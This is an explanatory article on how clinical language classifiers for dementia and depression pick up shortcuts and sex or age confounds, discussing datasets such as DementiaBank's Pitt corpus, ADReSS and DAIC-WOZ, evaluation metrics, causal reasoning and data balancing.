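# Shortcuts and demographic confounds in classifiers that detect disease from language

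## How disease is detected from language, and the datasets behind it

A clinical language classifier is a model that takes a person's words, as text or recorded speech, and outputs a diagnosis or a probability of one. Researchers have built many of them for dementia and depression, both of which alter speech. In 1921 the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described depressed patients who spoke "in a low voice, slowly, hesitatingly" (quoted in *Depression Markers in Speech*, Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli, 2026). People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, forget the names of things and describe them instead. Automated detection is appealing because a recording costs little and requires no needle or scanner, and because many cases go undiagnosed. *A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer's disease detection* (Petti, Baker and Korhonen, 2020) reports that 55% of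 American dementia cases have no diagnosis.

*A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2025) covers 242 papers that apply language technology to dementia. More than half concern detection, and the best accuracies on the standard recordings exceed 90%. Yet the reviewers found no evidence of such a tool in real-world use, and only 29% of the detection papers report statistical significance or assess how robust their findings are. It is also uncertain what the models have learned, because the patients and healthy volunteers in these recordings differ in more than their health, and a model can score highly by using the other differences.

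### From a recording to a diagnosis

Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, built a fairly typical classifier. They used recordings of 237 people describing the same drawing, about half of whom had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, transcribed the recordings. Other software reduced each transcript to 100 numbers, such as how varied the vocabulary was, how often the speaker repeated a word and how many words fell into various psychological categories. The team then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, to predict the diagnosis from these numbers. They trained it on 166 of the speakers and tested it on the other 71.

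Of the 33 studies that Petti and colleagues reviewed, 28 used spontaneous speech, usually a picture description or a conversation. Others asked people to name as many animals as they could in a minute, or to read a paragraph aloud. The task largely determines the vocabulary, because everyone who describes the same drawing needs the same nouns.

Human transcribers can mark pauses, repetitions and false starts, which are often the signs of decline a researcher wants. Speech recognition is far cheaper but, as Peled-Cohen and Reichart point out, it tends to lose them. It may also mix up the speakers. Lima and colleagues could not reliably separate the patient's words from the examiner's with software, so they kept both. They first checked on manual transcripts that including the examiner's words barely changed their features (the average correlation was 0.98).

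The main alternative to counting features is to start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network that has learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. Researchers then train it further on the transcripts to output the diagnosis, a step called fine-tuning. They don't have to choose the features in advance, but this also makes it harder to find out which ones the model used.

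The labels that a model learns to predict are estimates. In Lima and colleagues' data, clinicians diagnosed Alzheimer's without confirmation from brain scans or spinal fluid, so the group probably includes people with other dementias. Most depression datasets take their labels from a questionnaire that speakers fill in about themselves. A model trained on these labels learns to predict questionnaire answers, which is somewhat different from detecting depression.

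The basic rule of testing is that no speaker may appear in both the training and the test data. Otherwise the model can identify the speaker and output the diagnosis given for that speaker in training. In a small dataset, setting speakers aside for testing leaves fewer for training, so many researchers use cross-validation. They split the speakers into five folds, for example, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Larger projects use a development set to choose between versions of a model, and a separate test set only at the end. Scores on the development set overstate the model's performance because researchers picked the version that did best on that set.

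### The dementia recordings

Most dementia studies use all or part of the Pitt corpus. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine collected it between 1983 and 1988, recording older people taking language tests at yearly visits. It is now part of DementiaBank, a section of the online archive TalkBank. Nearly all researchers use the Cookie Theft test, in which participants describe a drawing of a kitchen where a boy takes cookies from a jar while the sink overflows behind his mother. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (2026) gives the instruction as "Describe everything you see going on in this picture", and counts 549 recordings, 243 from healthy controls and 306 from people with dementia.

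Many of those speakers came back several times. In *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection*, Niemelä, von Bonsdorff and colleagues (2026) kept one recording per person, which left 99 controls and 192 people with dementia. Other papers give slightly different totals, partly because later releases added speakers and revised diagnoses. The diagnoses came from clinical assessment and long-term follow-up. Participants had to be at least 44, with seven years of schooling and a score of 10 or more out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, orientation and language. The average age was about 65 for controls, 72 for women with dementia and 70 for men with dementia.

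Both groups in the corpus described the picture, but according to TalkBank, the word fluency and story recall recordings come only from the dementia group. A model trained on all the recordings can therefore use the task to predict the diagnosis.

*Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020) presents ADReSS, a balanced subset of Pitt prepared for a competition. ADReSS has 156 speakers with one Cookie Theft description each, 78 with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without. The organisers matched the groups by sex within five-year age bands, removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. Competitors trained on 108 speakers and tested on 48. Lima and colleagues used ADReSSo, a later and larger dataset from the same source. In the ADReSS training set, the patients averaged 17.0 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and the controls 29.1.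 Because this gap is so wide, a classifier's good score on ADReSS is evidence that it can detect established dementia, but little evidence that it can detect dementia early.

The Carolina Conversations Collection consists of interviews about health and daily life with people aged 65 and over. Its *Mission* page describes two cohorts. The controls, who have chronic physical illnesses, each gave one interview to a young clinical professional and another to a community member similar to them in age and ethnicity. People with cognitive impairment, mostly of the Alzheimer's type, each gave one to ten interviews to researchers and student visitors. The controls are therefore not healthy, and the two groups had different kinds of interviewers. By 2011 the collection held, by its own count, over 200 interviews with the chronically ill and over 400 with the impaired.

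Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, count 646 interviews in total, with 48 cognitively normal people and 284 with dementia. Peled-Cohen and Reichart list 125 people in each group, and it is not obvious how to reconcile the two counts. Sheng and colleagues could use only the speakers whose sex was recorded, which left 394 transcripts (323 by women) from 70 people.

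### The depression interviews

DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz) contains 189 interviews in which a person talks to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a researcher in another room. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, report that Ellie has a fixed set of 191 prompts, from questions about sleep to "could you tell me more?". The depression label comes from the PHQ-8, an eight-item self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. According to the review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), people who score 10 or more are labelled depressed.

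The extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews in the same format, 163 for training and 56 each for development and testing. Its metadata lists each speaker's sex and PHQ-8 score. Watawana and colleagues describe its interviewer as fully automatic, but *Depression Detection and Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) reports this only for the test set, with a mixture of Ellie and automatic agents in the rest. E-DAIC includes transcripts of only the participants' side, so Watawana and colleagues ran speech recognition on both sides. It made about 15 errors per 100 words on the participants' speech. They also corrected several depression labels that did not match the participants' questionnaire scores.

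The ANDROIDS corpus is Italian, and its labels come from psychiatrists. Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023), in *The Androids Corpus*, describe 118 speakers, 64 diagnosed with depression and 54 who had never had mental health problems. Most read one of Aesop's fables aloud and also answered a few questions about everyday life from an interviewer instructed to speak as little as possible. The interview part includes all 64 patients and 52 controls. The depressed group includes several diagnoses: 22 patients had major depressive disorder, 15 had bipolar disorder, and most of the others had some form of reactive or anxious depression. All the patients were in treatment at the time, which is another difference between them and the controls.

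These corpora record speakers as male or female, and many papers infer gender from that entry. Luz and colleagues call it gender, Lima and colleagues call it sex, and Altalhi and colleagues write "(reported) gender". From here on, "sex" means the recorded variable, even where a paper calls it gender. The ratio of male to female speakers varies a lot between corpora. The DAIC-WOZ counts come from *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) and cover only the training set.

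| Corpus | Women among the ill | Women among the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, one recording per person | 125 of 192 (65%) | 58 of 99 (59%) |
| ADReSS | 43 of 78 (55%) | 43 of 78 (55%) |
| DAIC-WOZ, training set | 17 of 31 (55%) | 27 of 76 (36%) |
| ANDROIDS, interviews | 43 of 64 (67%) | 41 of 52 (79%) |

In DAIC-WOZ, 39% of the women and 22% of the men are labelled as depressed, compared with 51% of the women and 66% of the men in ANDROIDS. A model that had partly learned to tell women from men would therefore score better on both corpora by predicting depression more often for women in DAIC-WOZ and for men in ANDROIDS. Tao and colleagues describe the ANDROIDS groups as matched, and the sex difference was not statistically significant in their test. This is a looser standard than the one-for-one matching in ADReSS.

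### What the scores measure

Suppose a model classifies 48 test speakers, half of them ill, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as ill | Passed as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Healthy | 3 | 21 | 24 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so a model that gets 40 of 48 right is 83% accurate. This measure is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, a model that labeled everyone healthy would be 71% accurate.

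F1 guards against that by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged speakers who are ill (19 of 22, or 0.86), and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of ill speakers whom the model flags (19 of 24, or 0.79). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.83. Some papers compute F1 separately for the ill and the healthy and report the average, called macro F1.

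The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags, here 3 of 24, or 12.5%. In screening, where most people are healthy, this rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Petti and colleagues report that 1 in 14 people over 65 have Alzheimer's disease. Among 1,400 such people, the model would correctly flag about 79 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag about 160 of the 1,300 who are not. The rate can also differ between groups. If the healthy speakers were 13 women and 11 men, as in the ADReSS test set, and all three people wrongly flagged were women, the rate would be 23% for women and zero for men. The difference between these two rates is the false positive gap.

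All these numbers depend on a cut-off, the probability above which the model flags someone, but the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) does not. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off is lowered. A common way to estimate the area is to rank the speakers from most to least likely to be ill, then average the precision at each ill speaker. If the order is ill, ill, healthy, ill, healthy, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of ill people in the data. That share is 0.5 for ADReSS but 0.66 for the 291 Pitt speakers above, so AUPRC values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

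### How little 48 speakers can settle

Forty correct answers out of 48 is a sample, and another 48 people would give a different number. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range computed so that in repeated samples it would contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of speakers and z = 1.96, a standard formula (Wilson's) is

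$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 40 of 48 it gives 70% to 91%. The true accuracy could be mediocre or excellent.

The small test set also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Luz and colleagues' own baseline, which used features of the transcripts, classified 36 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers correctly. Suppose a new model classifies 40 correctly, including all 36 that the baseline got right, which is the most favourable case for the new model. If the two models were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same model one time in eight. The false positive gap is even less reliable, because the test set has only 11 healthy men, and each one wrongly flagged raises the men's rate by nine percentage points.

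Published intervals do not always include the uncertainty from testing on few speakers. Lima and colleagues report a test accuracy of 76.5%, with an interval of 74.4% to 78.6%. They retrained the model ten times on resampled training speakers but used the same 71 test speakers each time, so the interval reflects only variation from training. Wilson's formula, which accounts for the number of test speakers, gives an interval of about 65% to 85%.

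### Clever Hans

A larger test set would narrow these intervals, but it would not show what the model responds to. The classic case is Hans, a horse that a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and he answered correctly even when strangers asked. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they did not know the answers to, Hans failed nearly all of them. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unknowingly straightened up when the count reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they moved.

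In machine learning, shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to rely on something that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with the intended task. A model trained on the Pitt corpus could use the speaker's age as a shortcut, since the people with dementia are on average about six years older than the controls.

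## When a predictive word is a marker, a confound, a proxy or an artefact

Whether a word is a shortcut depends on why patients and controls use it at different rates, and a transcript doesn't record the reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In one example, the team trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored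 just as well on the original test.

By this definition, researchers discover a shortcut only after it fails. To anticipate the failure, they need to know why the word is linked to the diagnosis.

### Four causal paths

A marker is a word that the disease causes a person to use (disease → word). For example, a person with Alzheimer's disease describing the Cookie Theft picture might call the jar "that thing". The link between the word and the disease should hold wherever the disease has the same effects.

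A confounder, such as sex or age, affects both the word and the diagnosis (word ← sex → diagnosis). Suppose women say "lovely" more often than men. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, where the depression label is more common among women, "lovely" would then predict depression, even if depressed people said it no more often than healthy people of the same sex. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, studied the same problem in tweets. They tried to predict where users lived, but location correlated with gender in their training data, so words typical of one gender became evidence of location.

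A proxy is a word or phrase that people use because of a circumstance in their lives that happens to be more common in one group. If more of the patients than the controls in a study are widowed, "my late husband" will predict the diagnosis. It won't in a study where the two groups have equal shares of widows. The phrase can predict the diagnosis even if widowhood has no effect on the brain and dementia has no effect on how people talk about marriage.

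An artefact arises when patients and controls go through different study procedures and the procedure affects their words. In the Carolina collection, student visitors interviewed people with cognitive impairment but not the controls. If patients asked their visitors about college, "college" could become a predictor of dementia. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia from X-rays at several hospitals but did much worse at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) studies a similar risk in clinical notes from more than one institution. If one institution supplies most of the positive examples, its writing habits predict the label.

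A single word can be linked to a diagnosis in several ways. "Husband" suggests that the speaker is a woman and that she is married, and depression might also change how often she mentions him. The link between sex and diagnosis can be an artefact of recruitment. Altalhi and colleagues note that women develop depression more often than men in all epidemiological studies. In the ANDROIDS interviews, however, a larger share of the men than of the women are patients.

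### Telling the paths apart

Word counts alone can't show which path links a word to a diagnosis. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses invented reviews to show that a word can correlate with sentiment without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" in a given sentence would leave the sentiment unchanged. "Isn't" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but if positive and negative reviews contain it equally often, it predicts nothing by itself. A marker of disease could go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose dementia makes people use a word less and ageing makes them use it more. If the patients are older than the controls, the two effects can cancel.

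A speaker's health, unlike the sentiment of a review, doesn't change when someone edits the text. Researchers instead need to ask whether the speaker would have used the word without the disease. Nobody can observe this, so they have to rely on what they know about the disease and how the study worked. Eisenstein similarly argues that spurious correlations can't be meaningfully defined without such knowledge.

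*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of medical examples that have the same causal structure but call for different treatment. Age is associated with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans because it raises the risk. Race can be associated with skin biopsy results because some groups have less access to a clinic, which distorts who appears in the data. A model should use the link with age and ignore the link with race, but it is impossible to tell from the data alone which link is which. The paper's rule of thumb is to ask whether the link would still exist in an unbiased setting where clinicians would use the model.

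A word that is unreliable by itself may still be necessary for a correct prediction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such words from irrelevant ones using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. In a film review, the film's title is low on both. "Not" has low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the other words, but often has high necessity.

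Joshi and colleagues removed two features from the internal states of a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy changed little when they removed an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks that they had planted in the data, but fell sharply when they removed the overlap in words between the sentences, which the task needs. In a depression interview, the word "sleep" is more like the overlap than the exclamation marks. A model that reacts to "sleep" alone will make mistakes, because "I sleep fine" and "I can't sleep" both contain it, but deleting the word would remove useful evidence.

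### Hard cases

Someone who mentions a therapist has probably already been diagnosed. The word is an effect of the disease (disease → earlier diagnosis → therapy → word), so on a literal reading it is a marker. Using it for screening is circular, though, because screening is meant to find undiagnosed people, and most of them have no therapist to mention. A marker that is useful for screening has to reflect the disease without depending on someone having already recognised it. A model can still gain a lot of accuracy from mentions of therapists in DAIC-WOZ, where Ellie asks about therapy.

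Age is a confounder because it raises the risk of dementia and also changes the speech of healthy people. Jones and colleagues still argue that a model predicting Alzheimer's outcomes from brain scans should use signs of age, because age and the disease will also be linked in the clinic. If the scan doesn't show the patient's age clearly enough, they would add it as a separate input. But the link may be stronger in a study than in the clinic, for example if researchers recruited old patients and younger controls.

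A classifier can still pick up age when age is left out of its inputs. *Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception* (2026) gave its classifier only acoustic features. The patients and controls in its Greek data differed significantly in age, and the paper warns that the classifier may have partly picked up age from the voice. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) accept that some use of age is legitimate. They call the use of age a shortcut when it affects how fairly the model performs across ages without considerably improving overall performance.

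Some signs of disease appear in only one group or take a different form in each. Brown and colleagues mention hereditary hair loss, which follows different patterns in women and men. Signs in speech may also differ between languages. *Disentangling Acoustic Cues* suggests that Alzheimer's disease affects timing and fluency more in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, while in Greek it can also affect pitch.

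Suppose that depression makes men swear more but has no effect on how much women swear. Swearing is then a marker of depression only in men, so a model that uses it correctly must give different outputs for the same words depending on the speaker's sex.

### Whether the output should depend on sex

Sheng and colleagues accept that sex is a prominent risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, but hold that a model predicting dementia from speech should do so independently of gender differences. The argument for this can be set out as follows:

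1. A clinical language classifier is supposed to report what a person's language shows about disease.
2. Words that only reveal the speaker's sex show nothing about disease beyond how common it is among men and women.
3. The model learns how common it is from the training data, where the figures depend on whom the researchers recruited.
4. When the model applies these figures to other people, it can wrongly flag more healthy people of one sex.
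5. Its output should therefore not depend on sex.

The third premise is well supported because DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS show opposite patterns. The conclusion is less clear because "not depend on sex" could mean either that the model flags the same share of women as of men (statistical parity) or that a person's result would stay the same if only their sex were different.

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) object to parity because it forces errors wherever one sex has more disease. If 10% of women and 5% of men are ill, and a model flags the same share, f, of each, it must be wrong about at least |f − 10%| of the women and |f − 5%| of the men. The two error rates add up to at least five percentage points, whatever f is. Sheng and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring parity on a balanced test set.

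Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove a more general version of the objection: removing information about sex or age from a model's internal states can't improve its predictions if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. In outline, an ideally trained model keeps only information that helps it predict the training labels. If it kept information about sex, that information was helpful, and it will be equally helpful on test data with the same distribution. Removing it can improve predictions only if the link between sex and the label differs between the training and test data.

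One reply to both objections is that prior risk should affect the diagnosis, but openly, as a separate number, rather than through word choice. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{healthy}\mid\text{words})} = \frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{healthy})}\times\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{ill})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{healthy})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an ill person is to produce these words than a healthy one. Suppose it is 4. At a prevalence of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the new odds are 4 to 9 and the probability of illness is 4/13, or 31%. At a prevalence of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the new odds are 4 to 19 and the probability is 4/23, or 17%. The evidence from language is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prevalence, which a clinician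 can check and replace with a better figure.

A model that learns prevalence through word choice learns the prevalence in its training data. The table applies the same likelihood ratio of 4 to the share of ill speakers in each of the two depression corpora.

| Source of the prior | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% → 31% | 5% → 17% |
| DAIC-WOZ, training set | 39% → 72% | 22% → 53% |
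| ANDROIDS, interviews | 51% → 81% | 66% → 88% |

The corpus determines which sex gets the higher probability. All four corpus figures are far too high for screening, where most people are healthy.

A hidden prior can also be counted twice. In the example where prevalence is 10% in women and 5% in men, the women's prior odds are 2.1 times the men's. If the model's output already included this difference, it would in effect report a likelihood ratio of 8.4 for a woman instead of 4. A clinician who applied the 10% prevalence to that output would estimate a 48% probability of disease instead of 31%. Word choice also does not reliably indicate sex, so the model would partly apply the women's prior to a man whose vocabulary resembled that of the women in the training data.

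Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in letting a model infer characteristics such as sex by itself. It might learn only the aspects of sex that matter for the disease, and in degrees instead of two categories, which could suit nonbinary patients better. They acknowledge that this is highly idealised. A clinician would also find it hard to check what the model had inferred.

Landeiro and Culotta's back-door adjustment gives the model each person's gender as an extra input during training, which greatly reduces the weights of words that merely correlate with gender. For a new text x, the method calculates the probability of the label y under each gender z and averages the results, weighted by how common each gender is in the training data: $\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z)$. In one experiment on tweets, where the confounder was strongly linked to the label in training but only weakly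 in testing, this raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. The drawback is that everyone gets the same average prior. In the Bayes example, with equal numbers of men and women, both people would get 24%, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man.

Entering prior risk explicitly is the better policy for screening, but it doesn't fully justify ignoring sex when weighing the language evidence. If depression makes only men swear more, the likelihood ratio for swearing differs between men and women, so each sex needs its own estimate. Age affects both the prior and the likelihood ratio, since it raises the risk of disease and changes how healthy people perform.

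Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, describe a system that scores Cantonese speakers on standard tests, such as recalling a list of words after a delay, and compares each score with norms for people of similar age and education. This accounts for the effect of age on healthy performance and lets a clinician see exactly what the person's age changed. The simplest version flags anyone who scores below the 16th percentile on a set of spoken tasks or more than one standard deviation below the norm on delayed recall.

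### Containing sex, using it and making unequal errors

Calling a model biased by sex may mean that its internal states encode the speaker's sex, that its output depends on that information, or that its errors differ between men and women, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A probe can test whether a model's internal states encode the patient's sex. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer to predict sex. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.90. The area is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. But it was also above 0.90 for a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to use sex in diagnosis.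 *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports areas of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 for sex in three newer image models. Such results are necessary to show that a model uses sex, but far from sufficient.

Sex can be detectable in a model that doesn't use it as a shortcut. Petersen and colleagues note that if a disease is more common in women, even a perfect diagnosis is correlated with sex. Joshi and colleagues found that breaking the link between a feature and the label in training may leave the feature in the model's states, because the task requires it in combination with other features. For example, a model that represents "not good" still encodes the presence of "not".

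Wrong labels for one sex can do more harm when the data reveal each person's sex. Jones and Glocker deliberately labelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy, then trained models on eleven combinations of medical images and group, such as chest X-rays and sex. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images revealed the group poorly, as eye photographs do for sex (an area under the curve of 0.64). But models tended to become less accurate for the mislabelled group when the images revealed it very well, as chest X-rays do for sex (0.98), because a model could learn a separate, wrong rule for that group. Similarly, if depressed men under-reported their symptoms on a questionnaire, a model could learn to miss depression in men, provided the transcripts revealed who was male.

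To find out whether the output depends on sex, researchers have to change the sex in the input and check whether the output changes. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares the diagnoses that language models suggest for male and female versions of short, clinician-written case descriptions with identical clinical content. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. A sensitivity test instead makes the smallest change that should alter the answer. Interviews are harder to edit than case descriptions. Changing "husband" to "wife" is easy, but women and men may also differ in the topics they raise and how they talk about them. Petersen and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with X-rays, where making a "male version" of a woman's scan could involve changing her torso, her organs and the way the disease appears.

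Unequal errors are the easiest to measure and can be large. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) reports that 43 of a speech model's 48 false positives were women. Women made up 67% of the sample, but that explains only part of the difference, because the false positive rate was 38% for women and 9% for men. The paper attributes the gap to formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which vary with both sex and depression, so a single model for everyone can confuse the two. It suggests adjusting the formants separately for men and women. Such a model would use sex more deliberately and might make more equal errors.

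Brown and colleagues tested when a model that encodes patients' age also performs unequally across ages. They trained chest X-ray models on data in which age was either balanced or strongly linked to the disease, and varied how much information about age the models encoded. Among models that encoded about the same amount, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. In the biased data, models that encoded more information about age also had more unequal errors, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

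The same team found that a model for skin conditions encoded information about age and was worse at detecting acne in older patients, but apparently did not use age as a shortcut. The correlation between age information and unequal errors was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the team counted a correlation of 0.22 in the original X-ray data (p = 0.02) as a sign of one.

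The mix of people in the test set can also produce unequal errors. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, a model that identified X-rays with no abnormality had a false positive rate three percentage points above the 20% target for Black patients. The difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. But even after resampling, the model remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

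## Why balancing by sex and age leaves shortcuts in place

Researchers most often guard against confounders by balancing the data, as the ADReSS organisers did when they matched patients and controls by sex and age. But they call several arrangements "balanced", and in some of these, sex predicts the diagnosis as well as it did before balancing.

### Equal totals

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes class, group and joint balancing. Class balancing gives a dataset equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and group balancing gives it equal numbers of women and men. Joint balancing makes the diagnosis independent of sex, so that women and men are ill at the same rate. Equal totals don't guarantee this. A dataset of 200 women and 200 men, half of them ill, could contain 150 ill women and 50 ill men.

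The following ratio measures the imbalance:

$$\alpha = \frac{P(\text{ill}\mid\text{female})}{P(\text{ill}\mid\text{male})}$$

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* introduced it to compare clinical notes from two institutions, and Sheng and colleagues applied it to sex and dementia. When half the speakers are women and half are ill, the two probabilities average one half, so they are α/(1+α) for women and 1/(1+α) for men.

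In the example, α is 3, so 75% of the women and 25% of the men are ill. A model that flagged every woman and no man would be right 75% of the time. On test data with the ratio reversed (α = 1/3), it would be right 25% of the time, even though the totals are the same. A change in α between training and test data is a confounding shift.

In the corpora described earlier, α is 1 in ADReSS by design, 1.1 in Pitt with one recording per person, 1.7 in the DAIC-WOZ training set and 0.8 in the ANDROIDS interviews. DAIC-WOZ also has a confounding shift between its splits. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) combines the training and development sets, where 38% of the women and 24% of the men are depressed (α = 1.58). In the test set, about 30% of each group are depressed. A model that learned to treat women as more likely to be depressed would gain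 nothing from this on the test set.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a large shift harms performance. They resampled collections of texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from two institutions, keeping all totals equal. Positive examples were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the main test reversed this ratio. In three datasets, the value of α in the test data explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the subgroup the model handles worst. Accuracy on data like the training data did not reliably predict accuracy after the shift.

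### What full balance fixes

Setting α to 1 does remove one kind of shortcut: words such as "lovely" in the earlier example, which predict illness only because one sex uses them more. For such a word,

$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{word}) = P(\text{ill}\mid\text{female})\,P(\text{female}\mid\text{word}) + P(\text{ill}\mid\text{male})\,P(\text{male}\mid\text{word})$$

If 80% of the people who say "lovely" are women and α is 3, the probability that someone who says it is ill is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so the word is evidence of illness. With the ratio reversed, the probability is 0.35, and the word is evidence of health. When α is 1 and half of each sex is ill, the probability is 0.5 whatever share of the word's users are women, so the word doesn't help the model predict illness.

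Full balance also makes test scores easier to interpret. In the ADReSS test set, a model given only each speaker's sex and five-year age band would classify 24 of the 48 speakers correctly. Luz and colleagues' baseline classified 36 correctly, so it must have used other information.

Schrouff and colleagues showed that balancing can help, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate low digits from high ones after replacing the top of each image with red or blue noise. In the training data, the colour nearly always predicted whether the digit was low or high. The network's accuracy was 94% on images where this link held, 72% on images without it, and only 38% in the worst combination of digit and colour. When they balanced the training data so that colour no longer predicted the digit, accuracy rose to 88% on the images without the link and to 84% in the worst combination.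 A probe could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal states.

Balancing also helped with real text. Tan and colleagues compared standard training with two ways of balancing the training data: discarding examples from the larger subgroups (downsampling) and repeating examples from the smaller ones (upsampling). The table gives worst-group accuracy after the confounding shift.

| Task | Standard training | Upsampling | Downsampling |
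|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital records | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

They also tried 15 more elaborate methods. The best of these averaged 0.62 and also used a form of balanced sampling. Balancing helped in the same way when the confounder was the patient's sex instead of the source of the text. It takes little effort and usually beats the alternatives, so there is a good case for it. But on the hospital records, worst-group accuracy was still below one half after balancing.

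### "Husband" in a fully balanced dataset

Even perfect balance between sex and diagnosis can leave a shortcut that treats the sexes very differently. Take an invented dataset with 100 people in each of four groups:

| | Mention a husband | Do not mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 60 | 40 |
| Ill women | 30 | 70 |
| Healthy men | 0 | 100 |
| Ill men | 0 | 100 |

Here α is 1, and a model given only the speaker's sex would score 50%. The rule "ill unless the speaker mentions a husband" correctly classifies 60 healthy women, 70 ill women and all 100 ill men, or 230 of 400 (57.5%). It wrongly flags 40% of the healthy women and 100% of the healthy men.

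A model could easily learn this rule. Of the 310 people who don't mention a husband, 170 are ill. That is 55%, just above a cut-off of 50%, so the model would flag all 310 as ill. The men would be flagged because they don't mention a husband, which hardly any man in the dataset had reason to do.

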